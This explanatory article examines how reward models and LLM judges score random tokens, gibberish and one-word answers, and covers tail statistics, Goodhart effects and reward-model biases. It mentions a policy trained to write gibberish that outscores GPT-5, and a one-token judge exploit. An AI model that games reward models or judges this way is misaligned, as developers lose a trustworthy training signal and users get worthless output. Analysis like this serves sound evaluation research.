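# How reward models and LLM judges score random, nonsense and adversarially searched text

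## Reward scores, reward errors and what a tail is

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should track how good the response is. Developers of language models use these numbers in place of human opinions because nobody could collect opinions on every response a training run produces. An LLM judge, which has a similar role, is a large language model (LLM) instructed to grade a response, often with a yes or no.

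Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF Book, an online textbook, divides the procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on those preferences. Third, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The textbook describes the reward signal as at best a proxy for what people want and warns that training can optimize it too strongly.

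One way to find where the proxy fails is to score text with no value, such as random characters, a lone colon, or strings built by a search program. Some of this text gets very high scores. How alarming that is depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed, especially how quickly they become rarer as they get larger.

### Tokens, policies and scores

Language models read and write text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, worked with vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens (Meta's Llama 3 models) and 256,000 (Google's Gemma). These contain words and word fragments in many languages, bits of code, emoji, whitespace and control tokens. At each step, a language model gives every token a probability of coming next, and a program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The policy is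 the language model that writes the responses to be scored. Every token has some probability at every step, so every string, including nonsense, has some probability too, though it may be extremely small.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model, remove the layer that outputs next-token probabilities, and add one that turns the network's final internal state into a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the one that a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two sides, connects scores to preferences:

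P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73, a lead of 3 gives 0.95 and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l) over all pairs, where r_w is the score of the preferred response and r_l is the score of the other. Each pair's contribution to the gradient is weighted by 1 − sigmoid(r_w − r_l), so a pair that the network already orders correctly by 5 points has a weight of only 0.007.

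This procedure does not set a score for text unlike the text in the pairs. Both responses in a pair normally come from a language model that writes fluently, so the network's score for a page of random tokens is an extrapolation. Even on ordinary text, the formula is a simplification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions, including that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, and that they do not depend on which annotator chose. Real preference data often violate these assumptions.

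The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences between them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write such a shift as r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where x is the prompt, y is the response and c is any function of the prompt alone. The shift cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared, so the best candidate also stays the same. The shift can change only comparisons across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not include.

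The offsets of real reward models still carry some information for comparing responses across prompts, although Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. They then kept the top-scoring 30 percent of a pool of responses to many prompts. For all six models, the kept responses had lower human ratings than those selected by raw scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

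A raw score therefore means little without a comparison answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) scored sequences of random tokens with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on a public ranking of reward models, and got an average of −3.42. That is low only in comparison with the average of +17.48 for answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 to the same prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 20.9 points gives the random tokens less than one chance in a billion of winning. Score ranges also differ between reward models. When Christian and colleagues asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a small Gemma-based reward model gave the token "LOVE" 4.56, among the highest scores in its vocabulary. A 4.56 from the Skywork model would be a poor score for an answer to a typical prompt in Zhang and colleagues' set.

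### Judges that answer yes or no

LLM judges often work on questions that have a known answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, define such a judge as a function J(q, a*, o) of a question q, a reference answer a* and the policy's response o. The judge outputs YES if the response agrees with the reference and NO otherwise, and training converts these to rewards of 1 and 0. Developers use a language model for the comparison because a fixed matching rule handles free-text answers poorly.

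A judge's "yes" can be interpreted without a second answer for comparison. If a judge accepts a blank space as the solution to an algebra problem, that is a false positive, and the judge's false positive rate is the share of bad responses it accepts. The error in a single verdict can never exceed 1, so the useful measure for these judges is how often they err, whereas a reward model's errors can also differ enormously in size. Some judges return a rating instead, and a scale with a top mark also limits the error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, for example, had two of Anthropic's Claude models rate helpfulness with a digit and averaged ten samples.

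### True value plus error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split a score into two parts:

U = V + X

U is the score, V is the true value of the response, and X is the reward error, all on the same scale. For a Bradley-Terry model, a natural definition of V makes the difference in V between two responses equal to the score gap that would reproduce people's actual choices. If people would pick one response over another 95 times in 100, its V is higher by ln(95/5), or about 2.9 points.

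In practice, only U can be observed directly. When a long, flattering response gets a high score, the reward model may be overrating length and flattery, or the response may really be more thorough. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a response can seem more helpful even to a careful reader. Gibberish, which is text that a human reader recognises as meaningless, removes most of this doubt because its V is close to the bottom of the scale. If its U is high, X must be large.

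In this example with invented numbers, someone asks how to boil an egg. Response A is a sound set of instructions and scores 4.0. Response G is gibberish and scores 7.0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people should choose G over A 95 percent of the time. Suppose they would in fact choose A 999 times in 1,000, which puts A's true value, V, ln(999), or about 6.9 points, above G's. If A's score is exactly right, V is 4.0 for A and −2.9 for G, and the error on G is 7.0 − (−2.9) = 9.9 points.

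The score of A may of course be wrong as well. But the difference between the two errors does not depend on that:

X_G − X_A = (U_G − U_A) + (V_A − V_G) = 3.0 + 6.9 = 9.9

The difference between the two errors does not depend on the zero point either, since adding 100 to both scores leaves U_G − U_A at 3.0. If we know only that A is better, and not by how much, the second bracket is still positive, so the error on G exceeds the error on A by at least 3.0 points. This is why experimenters who score nonsense like to have a good answer to the same prompt for comparison.

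Gibberish belongs near the bottom of the scale but not always at it, since fluent advice that gets someone hurt is worse than noise. There are also exceptions where such text is a good response: a prompt may request a random string, and "LOVE" is a fair reply to a question that invites one word. The probe's larger limitation is that an error on gibberish doesn't show that the reward model scores other text wrongly. Whether the error matters for a policy that writes fluent English depends on how likely that policy is to produce gibberish, or to drift towards it during training.

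### Reference distributions and tails

A reward model's score for a single string can have an error, but a tail is a property of the distribution of errors over many strings. It therefore depends on which responses are scored, and this choice is the reference distribution. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens and 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Although the same model scored both sets, the scores have different distributions, and one could have a heavy tail while the other does not.

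V hardly varies on random tokens, because practically all of the text is equally worthless. The distribution of U is then almost the distribution of X shifted by a constant, so the tail of U can be taken as the tail of the error. With an ordinary policy, V varies from response to response, so inferring the tail of X from the tail of U requires an argument. Kwa and colleagues treat a light tail in U as strong evidence of a light tail in X. They concede that V and X could both be heavy-tailed and add up to a light-tailed U, but consider this unusual.

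The tail function of a random quantity X gives the probability that X exceeds a level x:

F̄(x) = Pr(X > x)

It always falls towards zero as x grows, and what matters is the speed. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, a textbook, use the exponential distribution as the boundary. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail function falls more slowly than every exponential, however slow. Kwa and colleagues state the condition as

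e^(tx) · F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

and the textbook has a slightly more general version that also covers irregular tails. Any distribution that fails the test is light-tailed. Human heights are roughly Gaussian, which is light-tailed: the average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall and most are within 10 inches of that. Wealth differs between people by orders of magnitude. The Pareto distribution, a common model for such quantities, has a tail function that falls as a power of x, and that is slower than any exponential.

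The table below compares three textbook distributions. The last two columns give the values that a draw exceeds one time in a thousand and one time in a million.

| Distribution | Pr(X > 10) | Pr(X > 20) | 1-in-1,000 level | 1-in-1,000,000 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 (light) | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Exponential, mean 1 (light) | 0.000045 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 | 13.8 |
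| Pareto, minimum 1, exponent 2 (heavy) | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 31.6 | 1,000 |

Strictly speaking, no reward model can have a heavy-tailed error, because the definition concerns what happens as x goes to infinity and a model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many inputs. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 10^5107 sequences of 1,000 tokens. One of them has the highest score, and the tail function is zero beyond it. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. An experiment can support a claim of heavy tails only over the range observed, and a sample of 30,000 gives almost no information about strings that occur once in a billion draws.

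Claims about tails need care even within the observed range. Nair and colleagues describe how researchers in one field after another reported heavy tails based on intuitive but flawed statistics. Later work refuted some of these claims, including well-known ones about the structure of the internet and of power networks. Nair and colleagues advise against relying on any single estimation method.

### KL divergence, best-of-N and the reason tails matter

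Training moves a policy away from where it started, and KL divergence measures how far. For a new distribution P and an old one Q over the same responses,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

which is the average, over responses y from the new distribution, of the log of how much more likely each has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero if nothing has changed. A policy that always writes one particular response, which it used to write once in a million times, has moved ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. In RLHF developers commonly maximise the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, where β sets the price of moving. The aim is to keep the policy close to text on which the reward model is reliable. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(U/β) and rescales the total to 1. That exponential factor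 is one reason why the exponential makes a sensible boundary between light and heavy: if U has a heavy tail, the total is infinite for every β, and no ideal solution exists.

Best-of-N draws N responses from a policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, with no training. Many papers gave the KL divergence between the result and the original policy as log(N) − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse output only if all N draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^N, so the true divergence never exceeds log(2), or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats at N = 100 and keeps growing with N. It is nearly exact when each possible response is so improbable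 that N draws are unlikely to repeat one, as with long texts. The divergence is at most 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and at most 12.8 for the best of a million.

Training and selection both favor high values of U, which can come from high V or high X. Suppose that V follows the Gaussian in the table, that X follows the Pareto distribution, and that the two are independent. Among a million responses, the best true value will be around 4.8 and the largest error around 1,000, so the highest-scoring response will almost certainly be the one with the largest error, and its true value will be ordinary. If X instead follows the same Gaussian as V, the highest score will be about 6.7, with roughly half coming from true value and half from error, so selection does improve true value. Averages over ordinary responses would not show which case holds, because the cases differ in responses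 that are rare until training or selection searches for them. KL penalties do not remove the problem, since Kwa and colleagues proved that under heavy-tailed error some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and no gain in true value.

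## Scores on random token strings

The easiest way to test a reward model on worthless text is to score strings of randomly chosen tokens. Nothing guides the choice of tokens, so the results show how the reward model scores typical nonsense. Scoring thousands of these strings gives a distribution, and its upper tail can be taken as the upper tail of the reward error.

### Random strings against real answers

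Zhang and colleagues built each random string from 2,048 tokens, with every token in the vocabulary equally likely. For each of 100 prompts from a benchmark of open-ended questions, they scored eight strings (800 in all) and one GPT-5 answer. They used two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. In the table, "lowest" and "highest" are the lowest and highest of each prompt's eight string scores, averaged over the 100 prompts.

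| Reward model | Random, lowest | Random, mean | Random, highest | GPT-5, mean | Random strings that beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama version | −4.16 | −3.42 | −2.33 | +17.48 | 0% |
| Qwen version | −9.05 | −7.94 | −6.87 | +8.12 | 1% |

Typical nonsense scores badly on both reward models. Zhang and colleagues wanted this baseline because they had also trained a policy to write gibberish that outscored GPT-5. The low scores rule out the simple explanation that these reward models give high scores to anything unfamiliar.

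The random strings also score close together. If the eight scores for a prompt follow a Gaussian, their range averages 2.85 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for the Llama version and 0.8 for the Qwen version. The average GPT-5 answer then scores more than 30 standard deviations above the average random string on the Llama version, and about 20 on the Qwen version.

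With gaps this large, the 1 percent on the Qwen version (8 of 800 strings) is surprising. It is unlikely that eight strings on eight different prompts each happened to score around +8. Those strings alone would have put the average highest score about 1 point above the mean, and the whole observed distance is only 1.07. More likely, all eight came from a few prompts, perhaps just one. On those prompts, GPT-5's answer may have scored very low, or the reward model may have scored noise unusually high. The benchmark includes prompts about randomness, for which a random string may be a passable reply.

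Other kinds of gibberish can score quite differently. Before training their policy, Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ordinary answers, then replaced every token with another according to a fixed random table. The resulting text is meaningless but keeps some of the structure of language, because the same wrong tokens recur wherever the original repeats a word. These texts averaged −18.15 on the Llama version, nearly 15 points below the uniformly random strings. Yet about 1.1 percent of them beat the GPT-5 answer, while none of the uniformly random strings did, so an average is a poor guide to the highest scores.

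### The shape of the distribution

Eight strings per prompt are too few to show the tail of the score distribution. Kwa and colleagues scored much larger samples, though with two weaker models, Starling 7B-alpha from Berkeley and an OpenAssistant reward model built on Pythia 1.4B. Both had done reasonably well on *RewardBench* (2024), a public test of reward models. They are small and about three years old, so their score distributions may not resemble those of current reward models.

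Both models scored the 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens. The paper's main text lists Llama 7B-chat as one of the scorers, but the figure captions list Starling instead. The captions make more sense, since Llama 7B-chat writes text and does not score it. Llama 7B-chat wrote 16,000 texts for Starling to score, each starting from five random tokens and at most 133 tokens long.

Kwa and colleagues judged the shapes of the score distributions partly from probability plots. A normal probability plot shows the sorted scores against the values expected at the same ranks in a Gaussian sample of the same size. Gaussian scores form a straight line. If the highest scores climb above the line, the upper tail is heavier than Gaussian, but it may not be heavy in the strict sense, because exponential scores climb above the line too. An exponential probability plot therefore uses the values expected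 from an exponential sample instead. On that plot, a curve that flattens towards the top indicates a light tail, while a heavy tail makes the slope grow without limit.

The Pythia model's scores on random strings were approximately Gaussian. Starling's scores on texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were also approximately Gaussian, apart from a longer tail on the low side, and their exponential plot flattened towards the top. Both results suggest light tails.

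Starling's scores on random strings were harder to classify. Their distribution had a single peak, a slight right skew and an upper tail heavier than Gaussian. The exponential plot was compatible with a light or a heavy tail, and it had an outlier that Kwa and colleagues thought might indicate a heavy one. But a single outlier is weak evidence, because the top point often lies well off the line even when the tail is exactly exponential. The largest value in an exponential sample has a standard deviation of about 1.28 times the distribution's mean, however large the sample.

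Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the texts by Llama 7B-chat because a chat model is a more realistic starting policy than a source of random tokens. This is reasonable for their theorem, which concerns the starting policy's scores. However, the most relevant of the three samples then consists of short texts that continue five random tokens, not answers to users' questions.

### What a Hill estimate of 0.20 means

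The other diagnostic was the Hill estimator, a standard formula for the exponent of a power-law tail. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give a version equivalent to this:

H = (1/k) · Σ ln(Y_i / u)

Here Y_1 to Y_k are the k highest scores in the sample, u is the next score below them, and the sum runs over all k. Suppose the chance of exceeding a level y falls as y^(−α). Then, among the scores above u,

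Pr(ln(Y/u) > z) = Pr(Y > u·e^z) = e^(−αz)

so the logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Their average, H, is an estimate of 1/α.

H depends on k. A small k leaves little data, while a large k includes scores from the body of the distribution, where the power law may not hold. Analysts therefore plot H against k and look for a range where H stays level. Kwa and colleagues found no such range for the texts by Llama 7B-chat, and so no evidence of a heavy tail. For the random strings scored by Starling, H was about 0.20 at the higher values of k in the plot and fluctuated at the lower ones.

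Taken literally, 0.20 means a power-law tail with exponent 5, so strings scoring above a threshold would become 32 times rarer each time the threshold doubled. That tail would be heavy, and the theorem about high scores at almost no KL divergence would apply to a policy that wrote uniformly random tokens.

Kwa and colleagues nevertheless read the estimate as consistent with a light tail. They say this only briefly, but there is a good argument for it. Every Y_i is larger than u, so every logarithm in the sum is positive, which makes H positive even for light-tailed data. The table shows the values that H approaches in large samples from three known distributions, with k set to the top 1 percent or the top 0.1 percent of the sample. The last column uses the top 1 percent again, after adding 10 to every sampled value.

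| Distribution | H, top 1% | H, top 0.1% | H, top 1%, after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 (light) | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Exponential, mean 1 (light) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Pareto, minimum 1, exponent 5 (heavy) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

An exponential tail can give an H of 0.18 where a true power law gives 0.20. The top 1 percent of 30,000 scores is 300 scores, which gives H a standard error of about 0.012, so the two would be hard to tell apart. As the cut-off rises, H stays constant for a power law but slowly falls for an exponential. This difference would be clearest among the highest scores, but there are so few of them that estimates based on them are noisy.

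### The arbitrary zero

The last column of the table points to a more basic problem. The formula uses ratios of scores, which depend on where zero is, and the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model is arbitrary.

For two scores, 4 and 3, above a threshold of 2, the estimate is (ln(4/2) + ln(3/2))/2, or 0.55. Adding 10 to every score moves the threshold to 12 and lowers the estimate to (ln(14/12) + ln(13/12))/2, or 0.12. These estimates correspond to power-law exponents of about 1.8 and 8.5, although the reward model is in effect the same. In the table, adding 10 reverses the order of two distributions, giving the light-tailed exponential a higher estimate than the heavy-tailed Pareto. Starling's estimate of 0.20 therefore depends partly on where its training happened to leave the zero.

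In principle, the shift stops mattering far enough into the tail, because adding 10 makes little difference to scores in the thousands, but real samples seldom reach that far. *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator* (Rácz, Kertész and Eisler, 2009) simulated power-law samples of 10,000 values, shifted them by varying amounts and used an automatic rule to choose k. As the shift grew, the estimated exponents moved away from the true one and became more erratic. Multiplying all the data by a constant doesn't change the estimate, because the constant cancels in the ratio, so a reward model's units are not a problem.

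Some shifts make the formula unusable because it needs a positive threshold. The random strings of Zhang and colleagues averaged −3.42 and −7.94, so a Hill estimate for them would first require adding a constant, and the result would depend largely on that constant. Some reward models give negative scores even to ordinary text. *RewardBench* reports large negative scores throughout for models trained with direct preference optimization, a method in which the score is a sum of log-probabilities.

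Researchers still apply the Hill estimator to reward scores, sometimes in a modified form. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use it to decide how aggressively to select among a policy's responses to each prompt. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measure each score's distance from the top of the scale. The estimate then no longer depends on where zero is, but it does depend on the assumed maximum. With scores of 4 and 3 over a threshold of 2, the estimate is 0.75 if the maximum is 5 and 0.21 if it is 10. A "heavy tail" in their paper means that many responses score close to the maximum, which is not the property discussed here. With 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts, their estimates ranged from light to heavy, so a single figure for a reward model may hide large differences between prompts.

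A better tool for scores with an arbitrary zero is a generalized Pareto fit to the excesses, meaning the amounts by which scores exceed the threshold. As Belzile and Davison explain, for a wide range of distributions the excesses over a high threshold approximately follow

Pr(Y − u > x, given Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a power law with exponent 1/ξ, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that the scores have a finite upper limit. In the example above, the excesses over the threshold are 2 and 1. After adding 10 to every score, the threshold is 12 and the excesses are still 2 and 1, so the fit does not change.

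The sample of 30,000 would have been large enough for such a fit to be informative. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of top scores used in the fit. With the top 300 scores, a ξ of 0.20 would have a standard error of 0.07, putting it almost three standard errors from zero. With only the top 30, the standard error would be 0.22, too large to distinguish the same ξ from zero.

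The result of the fit would not depend on an accident of training, but the fit has other problems. Gaussian data converge to their theoretical ξ of zero so slowly that fits to them give negative values in practice. The lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed but also has a theoretical ξ of zero, so an estimate near zero would not rule out all heavy tails.

### How far a sample reaches

No estimator can make up for strings missing from the sample. In a sample of N strings, an event with probability 1/N turns up once on average. For N = 30,000, that probability corresponds to 10.3 nats (ln 30,000), and a one-in-a-million event has only a 3 percent chance of turning up at all. Likewise, when none of 800 random strings beats GPT-5, the true share of winners could still be as high as about 0.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence and assuming independent draws.

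Each additional nat requires 2.7 times as many strings, so larger samples extend the range very slowly. Kwa and colleagues needed about five hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to produce their plots. At the same rate, reaching 20 nats would take roughly nine years.

Ten nats is enough for some purposes. The 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat give fairly direct evidence of the scores that best-of-N selection would find on such texts, for N up to about 16,000. Reinforcement learning can move a policy more than 10 nats, and the conclusion then depends on extrapolation. Suppose two tails each have 1 percent of scores above a threshold and a scale of 1 point, but one has ξ = 0 and the other ξ = 0.2. At a probability of 1 in 30,000, or about 10 nats, the scores exceed the threshold by 5.7 and 10.6 points. At 1 in 10²⁰, or 46 nats, they exceed it by 41 and about 19,900 points.

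The highest score in a sample also does not show whether the tail is light or heavy. An earlier blog post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, cites maximum scores below 100 on two reward models, with about 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, as consistent with light tails, but these scores are consistent with heavy tails too. For example, the largest of 30,000 draws from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 5 is typically around 8, which is less than the roughly 10 expected from a light-tailed exponential distribution with mean 1.

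Random sampling can miss even very simple patterns. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a given token comes first in one random string out of 128,000 on average, a surprisal of 11.8 nats. If a reward model gave an enormous score to every string that began with that token, a sample of 30,000 random strings would miss the flaw about four times in five.

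## Scores on every possible one-token answer

A program can score every token in a model's vocabulary, so one-token answers don't need to be sampled. Christian and colleagues did this for ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Six of the models are built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. Nine ranked in the top twenty on *RewardBench* in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked 2-billion-parameter model.

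The highest score in such a set is the true maximum, so no extrapolation is needed. The set also covers all possible optimization on one-token answers, which with the Llama vocabulary extends to a KL divergence of 11.8 nats between picking tokens uniformly at random and always writing the best one. But the set covers very little text. There are already billions of two-token answers, so Christian and colleagues used gradient search for longer answers.

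| Reward model | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 | LOVE |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.27 | 1.01 | 0.07 | LOVE |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.42 | 3.46 | 0.88 | LOVE |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −18.70 | 2.39 | 1.12 | LIFE |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.61 | 3.09 | 1.13 | LOVE |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.14 | 0.18 | 1.76 | Love |
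| GRM-Llama3-8B | −14.24 | 0.88 | 0.50 | LOVE |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | −6.78 | 1.61 | 1.67 | freedom |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.03 | under 0.04 | 1.06 | LOVE |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | −5.28 | 1.40 | 1.46 | LOVE |

The models' mean scores differ by as much as 47 points, which matters little because the zero point is arbitrary. The spread of scores also differs by a factor of about a hundred, and even two versions of the same Skywork model have standard deviations of 3.46 and 1.01. A one-point gap therefore means something different on each model, and comparisons between models only make sense in standard deviations or ranks.

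### Skew and tail weight

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. For a score U with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

E[(U − μ)³] / σ³

The scores from all ten reward models have positive skewness, from 0.07 to 1.76. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero, and a positive value means the large deviations are mostly upward. Adding a constant to every score changes a Hill estimate but not the skewness.

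Positive skew does not show that a distribution has a heavy tail. The exponential distribution is light-tailed, but its skewness is 2, higher than for any of the ten models. If a reward model gave 1 point to one token in a hundred and 0 to all the others, the skewness would be 9.8, although no score would exceed 1. A heavy-tailed distribution can also have zero skewness, as Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom does because it is symmetric.

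The maximum is more informative. GRM-Llama3.2-3B has a mean of −6.78 and a variance of 2.60, and its top token, "freedom", scores 3.36. That is

(3.36 + 6.78) / √2.60 ≈ 6.3

standard deviations above the mean. In a Gaussian sample as large as this model's vocabulary, the maximum would be about 4.5 standard deviations up, and in an exponential sample about 11.3. The upper tail is thus longer than Gaussian but well short of exponential. The lowest score, −11.43, is only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. On GRM-Gemma2-2B, "LOVE" is 7.0 standard deviations up, against 4.6 for a Gaussian and 12.0 for an exponential.

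These figures are approximate because the means and variances cover only the tokens that the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up paper (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), ranks 85,517 of these shared tokens. For a sample of that size, the Gaussian and exponential maxima would be 4.4 and 10.9, so the conclusion is the same.

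The top scores show no sign of a heavy tail either. Christian and colleagues list the 22 highest scores for GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which run from 3.36 down to 2.16. The first 21 exceed the last by 0.53 points on average. If those excesses followed an exponential distribution, the largest would typically be around 1.9 points, but it is 1.2. A heavy tail would spread the top scores further apart than this. The check is rough because the 22 tokens are variants of only 11 words.

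### Mostly value, not error

The random strings were all about equally worthless, so the tail of their scores could serve as a proxy for the tail of the error. One-token answers differ in quality, because most of the vocabulary is code fragments, pieces of words and punctuation that are useless as replies to this question, while a few dozen tokens are good replies. Even a perfect reward model would produce a mass of low scores and a long upper tail, so a long tail here isn't necessarily error.

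The highest-scoring tokens are mostly sensible answers. Eight of the ten models score "love" highest, in some capitalisation. "Happiness", "joy", "imagination" and "compassion" appear further down the lists. GRM-Gemma2-2B also ranks "sonder" highly, an odd but meaningful answer. The word was coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

The Bradley-Terry formula, which converts preference rates into score gaps, gives some idea of how much of the gap true value could explain. On GRM-Llama3.2-3B, "freedom" scores 10.1 points above the average token. If people would choose it over a typical token 999 times in 1,000, the true gap would be 6.9 points, leaving 3.2 to error. If they would choose it 9,999 times in 10,000, the true gap would be 9.2 points, leaving 0.9. Nobody has measured the real rate.

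Changing the question gives better evidence of whether a reward model's scores depend on the question, because a token that the model simply overrates would keep its high score. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, words with negative sentiment got the higher scores. "War", "cancer" and "death" were among the tokens that gained most from the change.

### Where the errors are

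GRM-Llama3-8B is a clear exception. Its second-highest score in the entire vocabulary is for a control token that marks the end of the text, which is effectively an empty answer. The programming term ".Nullable" ranks sixth and "InterruptedException" twentieth. Lower-case "love" scores below the empty answer but is surely a better reply, so the model's error on the empty answer must exceed its error on "love" by at least the difference in their true values. A smaller model from the same developer, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, ranks code fragments at the very bottom. Neither model's *RewardBench* rank (17th and 19th) indicates how it scores such tokens.

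Some tokens score well as both the best and the worst thing, though few answers deserve to. Noncommittal ones, such as "depends", "subjective" and "impossible", are defensible replies to either question. Others are not, such as "Belgium", "recursion" and "Denise", which are among the twenty tokens with the highest total scores from GRM-Llama3-8B across the two questions. Their scores seem to depend on the token itself and have little to do with the question.

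The most troubling errors are low scores. The bottom of several lists contains slurs, profanities and words for sexual violence, as expected from training against harmful text. But ordinary names for racial, religious and sexual minorities also appear there, in some cases below malformed code. Several of these names also score poorly as answers to a prompt asking for the worst thing ever, so their low scores are not only due to being poor answers to a positive question. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words occur disproportionately in the rejected responses of the training data. Best-of-N would never select for these errors because they are in the lower tail, but training could still teach a policy to avoid the words.

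Related errors occur in longer text. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found that putting statements such as "I am a woman." in front of otherwise identical responses changed which response the reward models scored higher. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Skywork model scores the same response higher if the prompt mentions a white or male person. This bonus was larger for responses that the policy had written to those same prompts, so it does not quite cancel in training the way an equal bonus for every response to a prompt would.

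### The frequency effect

Reward models also tend to give higher scores to common words. Christian and colleagues compared the scores with word frequencies in British English and found a significant positive slope on all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common, which could explain some of the pattern. After they controlled for sentiment, the counts were two, five and eight.

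The paper describes the effect as surviving the control, which is fair for "worst" but generous for "best", where it disappears on eight of ten models. It survives on five models for "greatest", even though the scores for "best" and "greatest" are very highly correlated. This difference suggests that many of the slopes are close to the limit of what the test can detect. The effect is a mild tendency across thousands of words and doesn't produce extreme scores; "the" is in none of the top-twenty lists.

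Their tentative explanation is that the effect carries over from the base model, the language model that developers train further to make a reward model, because it learned to predict common words. Later evidence is indirect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how much more probable a response is under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, with some positive and some negative. Because the measure subtracts what the panel has in common, it captures a particular model's style rather than how common the text is, so the result is related to the frequency effect but doesn't replicate it.

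Several studies have reported that LLM judges give higher marks to text they can easily predict. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether this preference comes from post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They had two families of 7-billion-parameter models compare short stories at each stage of training. The models' preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point, with an upper bound of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. One family slightly preferred predictable stories before any post-training. This is consistent with the preference originating in pretraining, though comparing stories is quite different from scoring single words with a reward model.

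### Disagreement between reward models

The true value of a response does not depend on which model scores it. For two reward models on the same scale,

U₁ − U₂ = (V + X₁) − (V + X₂) = X₁ − X₂

so any disagreement between them is error in at least one, and nobody needs to know V to see it. Errors that both models share stay hidden.

Because the scales differ in practice, Christian and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They took about 7,500 topics from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. Each reward model scored every topic as an answer to the question of what the greatest thing, person or concept ever is.

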